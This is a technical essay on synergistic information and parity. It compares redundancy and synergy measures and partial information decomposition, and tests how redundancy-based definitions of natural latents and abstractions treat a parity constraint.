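# Synergistic Information, Parity and the Limits of Redundancy as a Test for Abstractions

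## What does it mean for information to exist only in the whole?

Synergistic information is information that several variables give together but no smaller set of them gives. The usual example is parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an even or an odd number of ones. Information theorists and students of complex systems use parity to show that a whole can have structure that none of its parts has. Parity is also a hard case for a recent theory of concepts by John Wentworth and David Lorell, who have proposed that good abstractions are information that many parts of a system carry redundantly, so that a person can read it off any one of them. Parity is near the opposite extreme, because a person needs every bit to work it out.

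Suppose someone flips two fair coins behind a screen and announces only that they match. This reduces the four equally likely outcomes to two, both heads or both tails, so the listener learns one bit about the pair. The listener learns nothing about either coin alone, since each is still heads with probability one half. The announcement helps to predict one coin only after someone has looked at the other.

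The coin example has three variables: the left coin, the right coin and the announcement, which counts as a variable because it could have been that the coins differ. In *Statistical Dark Matter*, Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2026) define synergy as structure in three or more variables that is absent from every smaller subset of them. Three is the minimum because a single variable has nothing to depend on, and any dependence between two variables is already visible in the pair.

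### Entropy, mutual information and conditional independence

The entropy of a variable X measures, in bits, how uncertain its value is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where p(x) is the probability of the value x. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and two independent fair coins have 2 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because a guesser will usually be right about it.

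The conditional entropy H(X|Y) = H(X,Y) − H(Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. The mutual information is the amount by which knowing Y reduces the uncertainty about X:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y).

Mutual information is symmetric, never negative, and zero exactly when X and Y are independent, as Pérez-Reche (2026) explains in *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems*. Suppose a clerk watches a fair coin toss and writes down the result. The coin and the record each have 1 bit of entropy, and their joint entropy is also 1 bit, so their mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. If the clerk makes a mistake one time in ten, the record leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the coin, and the mutual information falls to 0.53 bits.

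Now suppose two clerks record the same coin flip, and each independently makes a mistake 10% of the time. Their records agree 82% of the time and share about 0.32 bits. But if you have already seen the coin, one clerk's record doesn't help you guess the other's. The two records are independent *given* the coin, or I(X;Y|Z) = 0, where X and Y are the records and Z is the coin.

The coins behind the screen, by contrast, start out independent, with a mutual information of zero. Given the announcement, each coin determines the other, and their mutual information is one bit. So learning a third variable can remove a dependence, as it does for the clerks, or create one.

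### Three copies and three parity bits

*An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (Allen, Stacey and Bar-Yam, 2014) compares several systems of three bits. In one, all three bits are always equal. In another, the bits are random except that the number of ones must be even. Here are the probabilities of all eight joint states, with three independent fair bits for comparison.

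| State | Independent bits | Three copies | Parity constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 001 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| 011 | 1/8 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 100 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| 101 | 1/8 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 110 | 1/8 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 111 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0 |

If we cover the third bit in the parity column, the four possible states become 00, 01, 10 and 11, each with probability 1/4, as with two independent fair coins. Covering the first or second bit instead gives the same result, so every pair of bits is independent. But anyone who sees two of the bits can name the third with certainty. If they are 0 and 1, for example, the third must be 1, because the number of ones has to be even. The entropies, in bits, follow directly.

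| Quantity (bits) | Independent bits | Three copies | Parity constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of any one bit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Entropy of any two bits | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Entropy of all three | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Information one bit gives about another | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Information two bits give about the third | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The parity system is indistinguishable from three unrelated coins if you measure only one or two bits at a time, no matter how much data you collect. A researcher who computed every pairwise correlation from a million observations would find them all near zero and could reasonably conclude that the bits are unrelated. Only quantities that involve all three bits at once reveal the difference.

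The three-bit case, which textbooks credit to S. Bernstein, extends to strings of any length. Ten bits can form 1,024 strings, of which 512 have an even number of ones. Across those 512 strings, any nine of the bits take each of their 512 possible patterns exactly once. An observer who sees only nine bits therefore cannot distinguish them from nine fair coin flips. Bar-Yam (2004), in *A Mathematical Theory of Strong Emergence Using Multiscale Variety*, makes the same point about a string with a parity bit, where no set of observations of its subsystems, however complete, can reveal the constraint.

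### A function, a constraint and a stored bit

Writers on this subject use "parity" for at least three different things, and a theory of abstraction can treat them quite differently.

A *parity bit* is the XOR of other bits. It is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. Any ten flips of a fair coin have a parity, given by whether the number of heads is odd or even. Computing the parity leaves the flips independent, with 10 bits of entropy in total.

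A *parity constraint* is a rule about which strings can occur. If a process produces only ten-bit strings with an even number of ones, the bits depend on one another and their joint entropy drops to 9 bits. The parity never varies, so its entropy is zero, and all the structure is in the set of strings that can occur. Bar-Yam stresses that such a constraint is a property of the whole set of possible states, not of any single state. The string 0110100100 has even parity, but someone who sees it once cannot tell whether a rule or chance made it even, because half of all random strings are even. Twenty even strings in a row would be strong evidence of a rule, since chance produces such a run about once in a million tries.

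Bar-Yam calls this strong emergence and admits that the way the whole limits its parts is "conceptually disturbing (but allowed!)". The example is less mysterious than the term suggests, because on Bar-Yam's account the constraint comes from an environment that selects which states survive, and ordinary probability theory describes the result.

A *stored parity bit* is an extra variable that records the parity of the ten coins. Someone could write it on a card, much as some computer memories keep a check bit beside each block of data. The ten coins are still independent of each other, but the coins and the card together make eleven variables that obey a parity constraint. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) uses the smallest such system, a logic gate that outputs the XOR of two inputs, as the canonical example of synergy. The two inputs together give 1 bit of information about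 the output, while either input alone gives 0. Information theorists disagree about how to measure synergy in general, but in this case the whole bit is clearly synergistic.

The probabilities don't distinguish the card from the coins. In the three-bit system of Allen and colleagues, each bit is the parity of the other two, so any of them could have been the one computed from the others. But storing the parity on the card gives a passer-by one place to look it up. If someone pins up copies of the card in five rooms, the parity becomes highly redundant, even though no single coin contains it.

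### Abstractions as information that shows up in many places

Wentworth sets out the idea under test in *Abstractions as Redundant Information*. People can learn a good abstraction from many places and apply it in many places. Someone who doesn't know what pencils are made of can find out from any one of many pencils, and then predict what the others are made of.

Wentworth's physical example is a gear spinning in a gearbox. A patch of its surface a few nanometres across contains about a hundred atoms. Each atom jitters, but an observer can average the atoms' velocities around the gear's centre to get a reasonably precise estimate of how fast the whole gear turns. Any patch would work, and the speed estimated from one predicts the average motion of all the others. It doesn't predict the jitter of individual atoms. Given the gear's rotation, the jitter in one patch is independent of the jitter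 in a patch far away.

*Natural latents: the concepts*, an essay from the same line of work, argues from how people learn words that concepts should be redundant, meaning recoverable from many different samples of the world. A one-megabyte image has 8 million bits, so there are 2^8,000,000 possible images. To learn an arbitrary rule for which of them contain a dog, a learner would need roughly that many labelled examples. Children need between one and five. They must therefore do nearly all of the learning before anyone says "dog", by noticing patterns in the world and arriving at a small stock of candidate meanings. Different people have seen different dogs, so they can end up with the same candidates only if those candidates are recoverable from many different samples. This gives the theory a reason to require redundancy, though the essay concedes that the argument is sketchy. The argument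 also assumes that each person could have found the shared patterns in a separate sample.

### Latents, mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) give the current version of the theory in *Natural Latents*. Their standard example is a gas that has settled to an even temperature in a closed container. We can mentally divide the gas into well-separated chunks, each tiny by everyday standards but containing a vast number of molecules. We write X₁, …, Xₙ for the detailed states of the chunks and X for all of them together.

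A *latent*, written Λ, is a variable added to a model of the parts to summarise or explain them. Any rule P[Λ|X] that gives the probability of each value of Λ for each configuration X of the parts defines a latent. Temperature is a latent over the chunks of gas, and the unknown bias of a die is a latent over its rolls. The parity of a set of bits is also a latent over them, and so is the toss of an unrelated coin, so further conditions, given below, are needed to select among latents.

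*Mediation* requires that the parts be independent of one another given the latent:

P[X|Λ] = P[X₁|Λ] × … × P[Xₙ|Λ].

This holds in the gas to a close approximation. Two distant chunks are correlated because they have the same temperature, and this latent captures all that they have in common. Someone who knows the temperature can't predict the motions in one chunk any better by learning the exact motions in the other, because chaotic collisions have wiped out any finer connection.

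Redundancy requires that the latent capture *only* what the parts have in common, and it comes in two strengths, which *Calculating natural latents via resampling* distinguishes. *Strong redundancy* holds when any single part gives as much information about the latent as all the parts together:

I(Λ;Xᵢ) = I(Λ;X) for every i.

A thermometer gives the same reading wherever one dips it in a bucket of water that has come to equilibrium. *Weak redundancy* holds when all the parts but one, whichever is dropped, give as much information about the latent as all of them. With X₋ᵢ for all the parts except the i-th, the condition is

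I(Λ;X₋ᵢ) = I(Λ;X) for every i.

A thousand rolls of a biased die approximately meet the weak condition, since 999 rolls reveal the bias about as well as 1,000 do. They fall far short of the strong condition, because one roll reveals very little. The usual remedy is to group the rolls into larger parts, called *chunks*. If the first 500 rolls are one chunk and the last 500 are another, either chunk gives a decent estimate of the bias.

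Wentworth and Lorell now use a stricter form of strong redundancy, in which each part alone determines the latent, so H(Λ|Xᵢ) is zero or close to it. A *natural latent* satisfies mediation and a redundancy condition, exactly or approximately. Temperature is a natural latent for the gas. In the three-copies system, the repeated bit is an exact natural latent because any copy reveals it, and knowing it leaves no uncertainty for the copies to share.

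Some ordinary systems have no natural latent. One example is three flips of a coin of unknown bias. The flips are independent given the bias, but a single flip doesn't determine the bias. A latent that a single flip does determine can contain at most one bit, and would amount to the outcome of that flip, which the other two flips don't determine. So a system without a natural latent is not necessarily a counterexample to the theory.

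Natural latents guarantee translation between agents with different internal variables. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world but explain them with different latents, each of which satisfies mediation. They might be people from different cultures, or a human and an AI system. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of whatever latent Bob uses. Intuitively, both parts contain the value of Alice's latent, and anything the two parts have in common must pass through Bob's. They also prove the converse. Bob could use all of X₁ or all of X₂ as his latent, since conditioning on either trivially makes the two parts independent. To guarantee translation in those cases too, Alice must be able to compute her latent from either part alone, which is the redundancy condition. Given mediation, redundancy therefore follows from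 the demand for guaranteed translation, and relaxing it gives up some of that guarantee.

Three bits under a parity constraint fail the gear test, because knowing one bit doesn't help predict either of the others. The constraint can't be learned from any single bit or applied to one alone. Yet it is still a regularity, since it rules out half of all states and lets anyone who knows two bits predict the third without error.

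A reader of *Natural latents: the concepts* raised the same worry about a much less artificial case. A single atom from a dog reveals little or nothing about whether it came from a dog, a cat or an elephant, yet "dog" is exactly the sort of concept the theory is meant to explain. The reply in the thread granted that strong redundancy is too strict a condition here, but added that weak redundancy is too lenient, since one can remove far more than a single atom and still recognise the dog. Unlike a parity constraint, a dog can usually be identified from a fair-sized piece. But if some of what people mean by their concepts lies in how parts are arranged and not in any single part, it is an open question whether a theory built on redundancy is right to leave it out.

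## How are redundancy, synergy and mere correlation measured apart?

Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, with every chance of heads from 0 to 1 equally likely, and someone flips it twice. The flips agree two times in three, because a coin that has just landed heads probably favours heads. Two heads and two tails each have probability 1/3, and each mixed result has probability 1/6. The joint entropy is 1.92 bits, compared with 2 bits for two independent fair flips, so the flips share about 0.08 bits of information.

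Yet the two correlated flips share no non-trivial fact that someone could read with certainty from either one. Suppose Ann sees only the first flip, Ben sees only the second, and they want to be certain of writing the same answer to some question about the coin. If the flips are heads and heads, Ann's answer for heads must match Ben's answer for heads. If they are tails and heads, Ann's answer for tails must also match Ben's answer for heads. Both outcomes are possible, so Ann has to write the same answer whichever way her flip lands.

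### What each part contains, and what a mediator needs

Péter Gács and János Körner turned this test into a measure in 1973, in a paper called *Common Information Is Far Less Than Mutual Information*. Their common information is the entropy of the most detailed variable Q that each part determines by itself:

K(X₁;X₂) = max H(Q), subject to H(Q|X₁) = H(Q|X₂) = 0.

Two exact copies of a fair bit have a Gács-Körner common information of 1 bit, and the two flips have none. If two records of a fair coin differ once in a million times, their mutual information is 0.99998 bits, but their Gács-Körner common information is zero because all four combinations can still occur. Noisy data contain almost no exact redundancy, which is a good reason to want the approximate conditions that Wentworth and Lorell allow.

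Aaron Wyner came at the problem from the other side in 1975. Wyner's common information is the least that a mediator W can carry about the two parts while still making them independent of each other:

C(X₁;X₂) = min I(X₁,X₂;W), subject to I(X₁;X₂|W) = 0.

The bias of the coin is one such mediator, and it carries about 0.48 bits about the two flips. Another mediator carries only 0.43 bits. It is a hidden fair coin that two clerks report separately, each making a mistake 21% of the time, so their reports agree two times in three, just as the flips do. Wyner proved that, in this symmetric case, no mediator carries less information about the flips.

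For the two flips, the Gács-Körner value K is 0, the mutual information is 0.08 and the Wyner value C is 0.43. K can never exceed the mutual information, because anything that each part determines on its own is part of what they share. C can never fall below it, because any dependence between the parts has to pass through the mediator. The three values are equal only when both parts contain a definite item that accounts for all of their dependence. For two parts, this is also the condition for an exact natural latent in the strict sense.

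*What Is Redundancy?* (2026) illustrates the contrast with a collection of stories and a novel by the same author, where one of the stories is also the novel's opening chapter. If the rest of both books were random text, the mutual information between them would equal the entropy of that chapter, which a reader could cut out. Real books by one author also share favourite words and sentence structures, which add to the mutual information but can't be cut out as a separate item. The paper therefore defines an ideal object whose entropy equals the mutual information and which both parts contain in full. It concedes that for most distributions no ordinary random variable fits this description. For the two flips, such a variable would be a 0.08-bit fact that Ann and Ben could each read off, which the argument above rules out. The ideal object may help account for shared information, but it can't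 be what people learn when they learn a concept.

The word "redundant" can also mislead in the opposite way, because variables can be interchangeable for prediction without sharing any information. *What Is Redundancy?* gives eight observations of three inputs and an output, in which every pair of inputs is independent. The output is 1 only when all three inputs are 1. In the two observations where the third input is 1, the first two inputs agree. The third input and either of the others are therefore enough to predict the output perfectly, and the remaining input is unnecessary.

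### Three measures for many parts

Mutual information covers two parts. For n parts there are two standard generalisations. Satosi Watanabe introduced the *total correlation* in 1960:

TC = H(X₁) + … + H(Xₙ) − H(X).

This is the number of bits that someone saves by describing all the parts together and not one at a time. Te Sun Han later introduced the *dual total correlation*:

DTC = H(X) − [H(X₁|X₋₁) + … + H(Xₙ|X₋ₙ)],

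where X₋ᵢ again means all the parts except the i-th. Each term in the brackets is what remains uncertain about one part once the others are known, which makes it private to that part. Subtracting the private uncertainty from the joint entropy leaves the entropy that the parts hold in some kind of common.

Both measures equal the mutual information when n = 2. They can differ for larger systems, and the measure that is larger for copies is smaller for parity.

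For n copies of a fair bit, the separate entropies add up to n and the joint entropy is 1, so the total correlation (TC) is n − 1. No copy has any entropy left once the others are known, so the dual total correlation (DTC) is 1 − 0 = 1. For n fair bits under a parity constraint, the separate entropies again add up to n, but the joint entropy is n − 1, so TC = 1. The other bits together still determine each bit, so DTC = (n − 1) − 0 = n − 1.

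In 2019, Fernando Rosas and colleagues proposed the difference between the two, TC − DTC, as a single score called the *O-information*. It is positive when redundancy dominates and negative when synergy does.

| System | Total correlation | Dual total correlation | O-information |
|---|---|---|---|
| n copies of a bit | n − 1 | 1 | n − 2 |
| n bits under a parity constraint | 1 | n − 1 | 2 − n |
| Ten copies | 9 | 1 | 8 |
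| Ten bits under a parity constraint | 1 | 9 | −8 |
| Three flips of a coin of unknown bias | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

With n = 2 the first two rows agree, because two bits have even parity exactly when they are equal. The flips of the unknown coin have slightly positive O-information, which indicates redundancy, even though they have no common information in the Gács-Körner sense. Positive O-information therefore does not guarantee that the parts share something that can be extracted from each of them.

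### Small dual total correlation and hidden cases

The dual total correlation has a direct link to mediators. Suppose a latent Λ makes all the parts independent. Knowing Λ as well as the other parts can only reduce the uncertainty about Xᵢ, and once Λ is known the other parts add nothing, so

H(Xᵢ|X₋ᵢ) ≥ H(Xᵢ|X₋ᵢ,Λ) = H(Xᵢ|Λ).

Summing this over the parts gives DTC ≤ I(X;Λ), so any mediator must carry at least as many bits about the system as the system's dual total correlation. For n copies of a bit, the bound is 1 bit, and the copied bit meets it exactly. For n bits under a parity constraint, the bound is n − 1 bits, which is the entropy of the entire string.

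So a system with a mediator that carries little information has a small dual total correlation. Tim Austin's *Multi-variate Correlation and Mixtures of Product Measures* (2018) proves a partial converse for systems with many parts, where "small" means growing more slowly than the number of parts. If the dual total correlation is small, the system is a mixture of a limited number of cases, and in most of those cases the parts are close to independent. One can picture drawing a case at random and then drawing the parts almost separately. With n copies, the cases are "all zeros" and "all ones". With n flips of the unknown coin, the cases are the possible biases, and the dual total correlation grows no faster than about half the logarithm of n.

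If the total correlation is small, the whole system is close to one with independent parts, meaning that one could convert samples of one system into samples of the other by altering a small fraction of the parts on average. A parity constraint is an example: its total correlation is just 1 bit, and flipping at most one bit gives a random string even parity.

Parity's dual total correlation is almost as large as it could be, yet parity is within one bit-flip of independence. A large dual total correlation therefore doesn't rule out a simple approximate description, and the converse of Austin's theorem does not hold. For the same reason, any method that tolerates errors in a few parts out of thousands will fail to detect a parity constraint.

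### Two systems that the standard measures cannot separate

The O-information is a difference, so a score of zero can mean that a system has neither redundancy nor synergy, or equal amounts of both. James and Crutchfield (2016), in *Multivariate Dependence Beyond Shannon Information*, built a pair of distributions that makes this problem much worse. Each distribution has three two-bit variables, X, Y and Z.

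X, Y and Z each have two bits. In the *dyadic* distribution, all dependence is between pairs. Each pair of variables has one bit in common, and no bit is common to all three. In the *triadic* distribution, all dependence involves three variables at once. The first bits obey a parity constraint, and the second bits are all equal.

The measures above add up over independent subsystems. A pair of equal bits contributes 1 to the total correlation and 1 to the dual total correlation, and the dyadic distribution has three such pairs, so both totals are 3. In the triadic distribution, the copies contribute 2 and 1 while the parity constraint contributes 1 and 2, so both totals are again 3. The O-information is therefore zero for both distributions. Every entropy, mutual information and conditional mutual information also has the same value in the two systems, as does any measure built by adding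 and subtracting those quantities.

James and Crutchfield describe an experiment where this would matter. A researcher places three probes in a cluster of neurons, each touching two neurons and reporting which are active. With the usual measures, the researcher could not distinguish three synchronised pairs from one synchronised trio and a second trio whose activity follows XOR.

Of more than two dozen measures in the survey, five separated the systems. One of them, the Gács-Körner common information, is 1 bit for the triadic distribution, because of the copied bit, and 0 for the dyadic one, where no bit is shared by all three variables. Wyner's common information is 3 bits for both, so it does not separate them. Another of the five compares each system with the most random one that has the same pairwise statistics. Those statistics determine the whole dyadic distribution but miss the parity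 constraint in the triadic one.

They also showed how to hide such dependence in larger systems. For example, if each bit of an XOR relation is replaced with the parity of two new bits, an analyst must group the six variables correctly before the three-way relation appears. Searching all the groupings quickly becomes infeasible as the number of variables grows.

### Partial information decomposition

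The most ambitious of the five measures is *partial information decomposition*, which Williams and Beer (2010) proposed in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*. They wanted to give redundancy and synergy separate non-negative numbers so that the two would not cancel each other.

One starts by choosing a target T and two sources, S₁ and S₂. The total to divide up is I(S₁,S₂;T), the information that the sources jointly give about the target. It has four parts. The *redundant* part is what either source gives by itself. Each source may also have a *unique* part that the other lacks, and the *synergistic* part is available only from the two together. The parts have to add up correctly:

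I(S₁;T) = Red + Un₁

I(S₂;T) = Red + Un₂

I(S₁,S₂;T) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn

Ordinary information theory gives the left-hand sides of the three equations, but the equations contain four unknowns. Someone must therefore define one of the parts, usually the redundancy, to solve for the other three.

For the XOR of two fair bits, the parts can be found without choosing a definition of redundancy, as long as none of them can be negative. Neither source alone gives any information about the output, so the redundant and unique parts are zero and the whole bit is synergy.

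The AND gate is harder to decompose. Its output is 1 only if both inputs are 1, which happens a quarter of the time, so its entropy is 0.811 bits. If one input is 0, the output must be 0, but if that input is 1, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so each input alone gives 0.311 bits, and both together give all 0.811. If the redundancy is r, each unique part is 0.311 − r and the synergy is 0.189 + r. The equations don't determine r, so *Quantifying Synergistic Information* (Griffith, 2014) gives only bounds for this gate. The table shows the range that the equations allow, including a third case in which the target is a copy of both bits.

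| Target | One source alone | Both sources | Redundant | Unique, each | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | 0.311 | 0.811 | 0 to 0.311 | 0.311 to 0 | 0.189 to 0.5 |
| Copy of both bits | 1 | 2 | 0 to 1 | 1 to 0 | 0 to 1 |

Where AND falls in its range depends on the definition of redundancy. Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *Reconsidering unique information*, point out that if both inputs are 0, an observer of either can deduce that the output is 0. The inputs can therefore share information about the output even though they are independent, and their measure puts the redundancy at the top of the range, 0.311 bits. *What Is Redundancy?* holds instead that a redundant term in a decomposition requires mutual information between the inputs. Independent inputs then have no redundancy, which leaves AND with 0.189 bits of synergy.

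The decomposition separates the two James and Crutchfield systems, but only under later definitions of redundancy. With X and Y as the sources and Z as the target, these definitions give the dyadic distribution 1 bit of unique information from each source. They give the triadic distribution 1 bit of redundancy, from the copied bit, and 1 bit of synergy, from the parity constraint. The original definition gives both systems 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy.

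### What was wrong with the original measure

Williams and Beer defined redundancy by first computing, for each value of the target, how much each source reduces the surprise of that value on average. They then took the smaller figure for each value and averaged these over the values, weighted by probability. In the AND gate, each input gives 1 bit about the output 1 and 0.08 bits about the output 0, so the weighted average is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.08, or 0.311 bits. All of this counts as redundant because the two inputs give equal amounts of information about each output.

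Harder, Salge and Polani (2012), in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*, objected that this measure compares amounts of information and ignores its content. Their example is the copy in the last row of the table. Two people flip separate coins, and the target is the pair of results. Each coin gives 1 bit about every possible pair, so the minimum is always 1 bit, and the measure assigns 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy. But each coin gives only its own half of the pair. Griffith calls the result "palpably strange", since the wires in the corresponding circuit never touch.

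Harder and colleagues therefore proposed an *identity property*, which requires that when the target is a copy of the two sources, the redundancy equals the mutual information between them. For two independent coins, that is zero. The measure that Rauh and colleagues use has this property. It holds the relation of each source to the target fixed, rearranges everything else so that the sources jointly give as little information as possible about the target, and counts the drop in information as synergy. For XOR, the drop is the full bit. When the target is a copy of the two coins, no rearrangement is possible, so synergy and redundancy are both zero.

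*Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025) presents a serious argument against the identity property, although the property seems hard to reject. Redundancy can be understood as what two observers both know. If two independent fair coins both show tails and each observer sees a different coin, both observers know that at least one coin shows tails. This shared knowledge rules out heads-heads and raises the probability of the true pair from 1/4 to 1/3, which is worth 0.415 bits. On this reading, independent coins have some redundancy about their joint result, and a measure can report it without confusing the amount of information with its content.

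### Three sources, and the latest impossibility results

With three sources the decomposition has 18 parts and 7 equations, and with four it has 166 parts and 15 equations. The extra parts describe mixed arrangements, such as information available either from S₁ alone or from S₂ and S₃ together. Parity causes serious problems for the decomposition when there are three or more sources.

Rauh and colleagues took three bits under a parity constraint as the sources and the whole triple as the target. The triple has 2 bits of entropy. Every pair of bits is independent, so by the identity property no pair has any redundancy. But each bit's value is available either from that bit or from the other two together, which makes a 1-bit part for each of the three bits. These parts total 3 bits, which exceeds the triple's entropy, so some other part must be negative. Therefore, no decomposition of this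 type can keep both the identity property and non-negative parts.

For a while, it seemed possible to avoid the problem by dropping the contested identity property. Matthias and colleagues showed in December 2025 that this isn't enough. Ordinary mutual information is never negative, doesn't depend on how the outcomes are labelled, and obeys a chain rule, so the information about a two-part target is the information about the first part plus what remains about the second once the first is known. They proved that no decomposition can have all three properties, even with only two sources.

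Their proof again uses XOR. The sources are two fair coins, and the target consists of the first coin and the XOR of both. If we start with the first coin, there is no redundancy because the second source carries no information about it. Once the first coin is known, the first source adds no information about the XOR, so the total is 0 bits. If we start with the XOR, there is again no redundancy at first, because neither source alone carries information about it. But once the XOR is known, each source determines the first coin, which creates 1 bit of redundancy. The announcement about the two hidden coins had the same effect. The total therefore depends on the order in which we take the components, even though the target is the same.

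No measure can have every desired property. The original measure violates the chain rule, and so does the one that Rauh and colleagues use, which also covers only two sources. A measure based on common knowledge satisfies the chain rule but allows negative parts. For XOR, it gives a redundancy of −0.585 bits. If both inputs are 0, the observers both know that at least one input is 0, and this lowers the probability of the true output from 1/2 to 1/3. Matthias and colleagues call such knowledge misleading and regard the negative number as meaningful. But XOR then has only 0.415 bits of synergy, so even the textbook example of synergy depends on assuming that the parts can't be negative.

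*Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (Lyu, Clark and Raviv, 2026) argues that the problem lies in the list of parts itself. It constructs two systems, each with three sources and a three-bit target. In both, each target bit can be recovered either from one particular source or from the other two together, so the same three parts are 1 bit each and all others are zero. But the sources give 3 bits about the target in the system where the target bits are independent, and only 2 in the system where the target bits obey a parity constraint. No formula can recover the total from the parts, because the two systems have identical parts and different totals. The same researchers' *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) had already proved a version of this result, and it attributes the overcount to counting the same synergistic information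 more than once.

Their theorem assumes that each part has the value that its label suggests. A measure can assign other values and still get the sum right, but then the labels no longer describe the values accurately. Lyu and colleagues would instead change the rule for adding the parts, and they have a corrected rule that works for three variables. Matthias and colleagues reply that if the parts don't add up to the mutual information, they no longer decompose it. They also note that researchers have successfully trained neural networks with these quantities as objectives, so a measure can be useful without satisfying every axiom.

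A more basic difficulty in applying the method to abstractions is that a decomposition needs a target, and three bits under a parity constraint do not come with one. If someone picks one bit as the target, the other two give 1 bit of synergy about it. But the system has 2 bits of entropy, and James and Crutchfield object that the framework offers no way to classify the remaining 1 bit of entropy. Gács-Körner and Wyner common information, total correlation and dual total correlation need no target. Neither do mediation and redundancy as conditions on a latent, so one can apply them to a parity constraint without first settling how to measure synergy.

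## What do redundancy-based definitions of abstraction return for a parity constraint?

The mediation and redundancy conditions and two earlier definitions based on resampling give different answers for n bits under a parity constraint when n is at least 3. Some return nothing, others return the entire string, and grouping the same bits differently can change the answer.

### The strict definition finds no natural latent

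Wentworth and Lorell require each part alone to determine the latent. For the parity bits, only a constant latent meets this condition. The first two bits are independent, so all four of their combinations occur, and a latent that each bit alone determines must have the same value for every string. Ann and Ben had to write the same answer for every outcome of their two flips for the same reason.

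The looser form of strong redundancy requires only that any one bit gives as much information about the latent as all the bits together. Under a parity constraint, this lets the latent contain unrelated noise, such as a coin toss, but still no information about the bits.

Mediation, by contrast, requires the latent to determine every bit. Suppose the bits are independent given the latent, and that for some value of the latent one bit could still be 0 or 1. Then that bit could change while the others stayed the same, which would change the number of ones from even to odd, and the constraint forbids this. A mediator therefore carries all n − 1 bits of the string's entropy, the same figure that the dual total correlation gave as a lower bound.

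For ten bits, a redundant latent carries 0 bits of information about the string and a mediator carries 9. No latent can be both, so there is no natural latent. The two amounts are equal only when n is 2, because the bits are then copies of each other.

### Weak redundancy returns the whole string

Weak redundancy is much easier to satisfy because it only requires that a variable can be computed from all the bits but one. Under a parity constraint, any n − 1 bits determine the last one, so every function of the string satisfies weak redundancy. Adding the mediation condition then leaves the string itself, since nothing smaller makes the bits independent.

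The string is therefore an exact natural latent in the weak sense, but it is useless as a summary because the abstraction it gives for ten bits under a parity constraint is all ten bits.

Without the parity constraint, the flips are independent and need no mediator. Dropping a flip loses whatever a latent contained about it, so only a constant latent satisfies both conditions. Imposing even parity raises the information in the natural latent from 0 bits to 9 for ten flips, and from 0 to 999 for a thousand, even though changing at most one flip gives any sequence even parity.

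The jump doesn't depend on the constraint being perfect. Let odd strings have a total probability e, spread evenly over them. Someone who knows all the bits but one is then uncertain about the last by

h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

bits. At e = 1% this is 0.08 bits, so the entire string still satisfies weak redundancy to a good approximation, and it still mediates exactly.

### Resampling one bit at a time

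*Abstractions as Redundant Information* uses an earlier definition, in which a process starts with a value for each variable. Each step picks one variable at random and replaces its value with a new draw from its distribution given all the others. The redundant information is what can still be learned about the initial values from the final ones after many steps.

The essay's example is a collection of human genomes. At most positions all the genomes agree, so a redrawn genome gets the same letter. Where 10% of them have a mutation, the redrawn genome has it with a probability of roughly 10%, whether or not the discarded genome had it. Redrawing a genome therefore preserves only what it shares with the others.

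Under an exact parity constraint, the other bits determine any bit the procedure discards, so the new value always equals the old one. The string never changes, and all n − 1 bits of information survive forever. The essay describes the same behaviour for a coin and a perfectly accurate record of it, which restore each other indefinitely. The coin's bit is redundant in the ordinary sense, since one can read it in two places, but the parity string survives even though no bit carries information about any other. The procedure tests whether the rest of the system can restore a part, which is a much easier condition to meet than appearing in many places.

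The difference appears when the constraint is noisy. Suppose again that odd strings have total probability e. Each redraw then leaves the string odd with probability e, regardless of earlier redraws. Starting from an even string, the first wrong bit appears after 1/e redraws on average, or 100 redraws if e is 1%. The next redraw will most likely make the parity even again, but by changing a different bit. The string then has two wrong bits but satisfies the constraint, so later redraws don't tend to restore the original bits.

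If someone sweeps through the bits in order, the probability that a given bit matches its original value after s sweeps is

½ [1 + (1 − 2e)²ˢ].

With e = 1%, this is 68% after 25 sweeps and 51% after 100, which is barely better than guessing. The formula does not depend on the number of bits, so a million bits lose information as fast per sweep as ten do.

*Abstractions as Redundant Information* considers n measurements of a stick's length, each with a typical error σ. If we redraw the length given the measurements, it lands about σ/√n from their average. If we then redraw the measurements given the new length, their average moves by a similar amount. These steps form a random walk, so after T rounds the length has drifted by roughly σ√(T/n). With an error of 1 cm and 100 rounds, the drift is around 1 cm for 100 measurements and 1 mm for 10,000. So with enough measurements, the length changes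 little over any fixed number of rounds, and in this practical sense the essay counts it as abstract information. Adding more bits to a noisy parity constraint does not protect it in this way.

*Natural Abstractions* points out that redrawing one variable at a time is a lenient test, because information can pass it by being in just two variables, and suggests redrawing several at once. With a parity constraint, repeatedly redrawing two bits at a time reduces the surviving information from n − 1 bits to zero. The remaining bits determine only whether the pair must match or differ, so each redraw changes both bits or neither, with equal probability. Repeating this on different pairs erases the original string, and for three bits two redraws on different pairs are enough. Exact copies pass both versions of the test, since one remaining copy is enough to restore the others.

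### Resampling every bit at once

Wentworth and Lorell later replaced the repeated process with a single step. They redraw all the parts simultaneously, each from its distribution given the *original* values of the others, and use the resulting list X′ as the latent. If a natural latent exists, each part consists roughly of the latent's value and some private noise, so the step keeps the value and replaces the noise. In a gas, for example, the redrawn chunks have the old temperature and new molecular motions.

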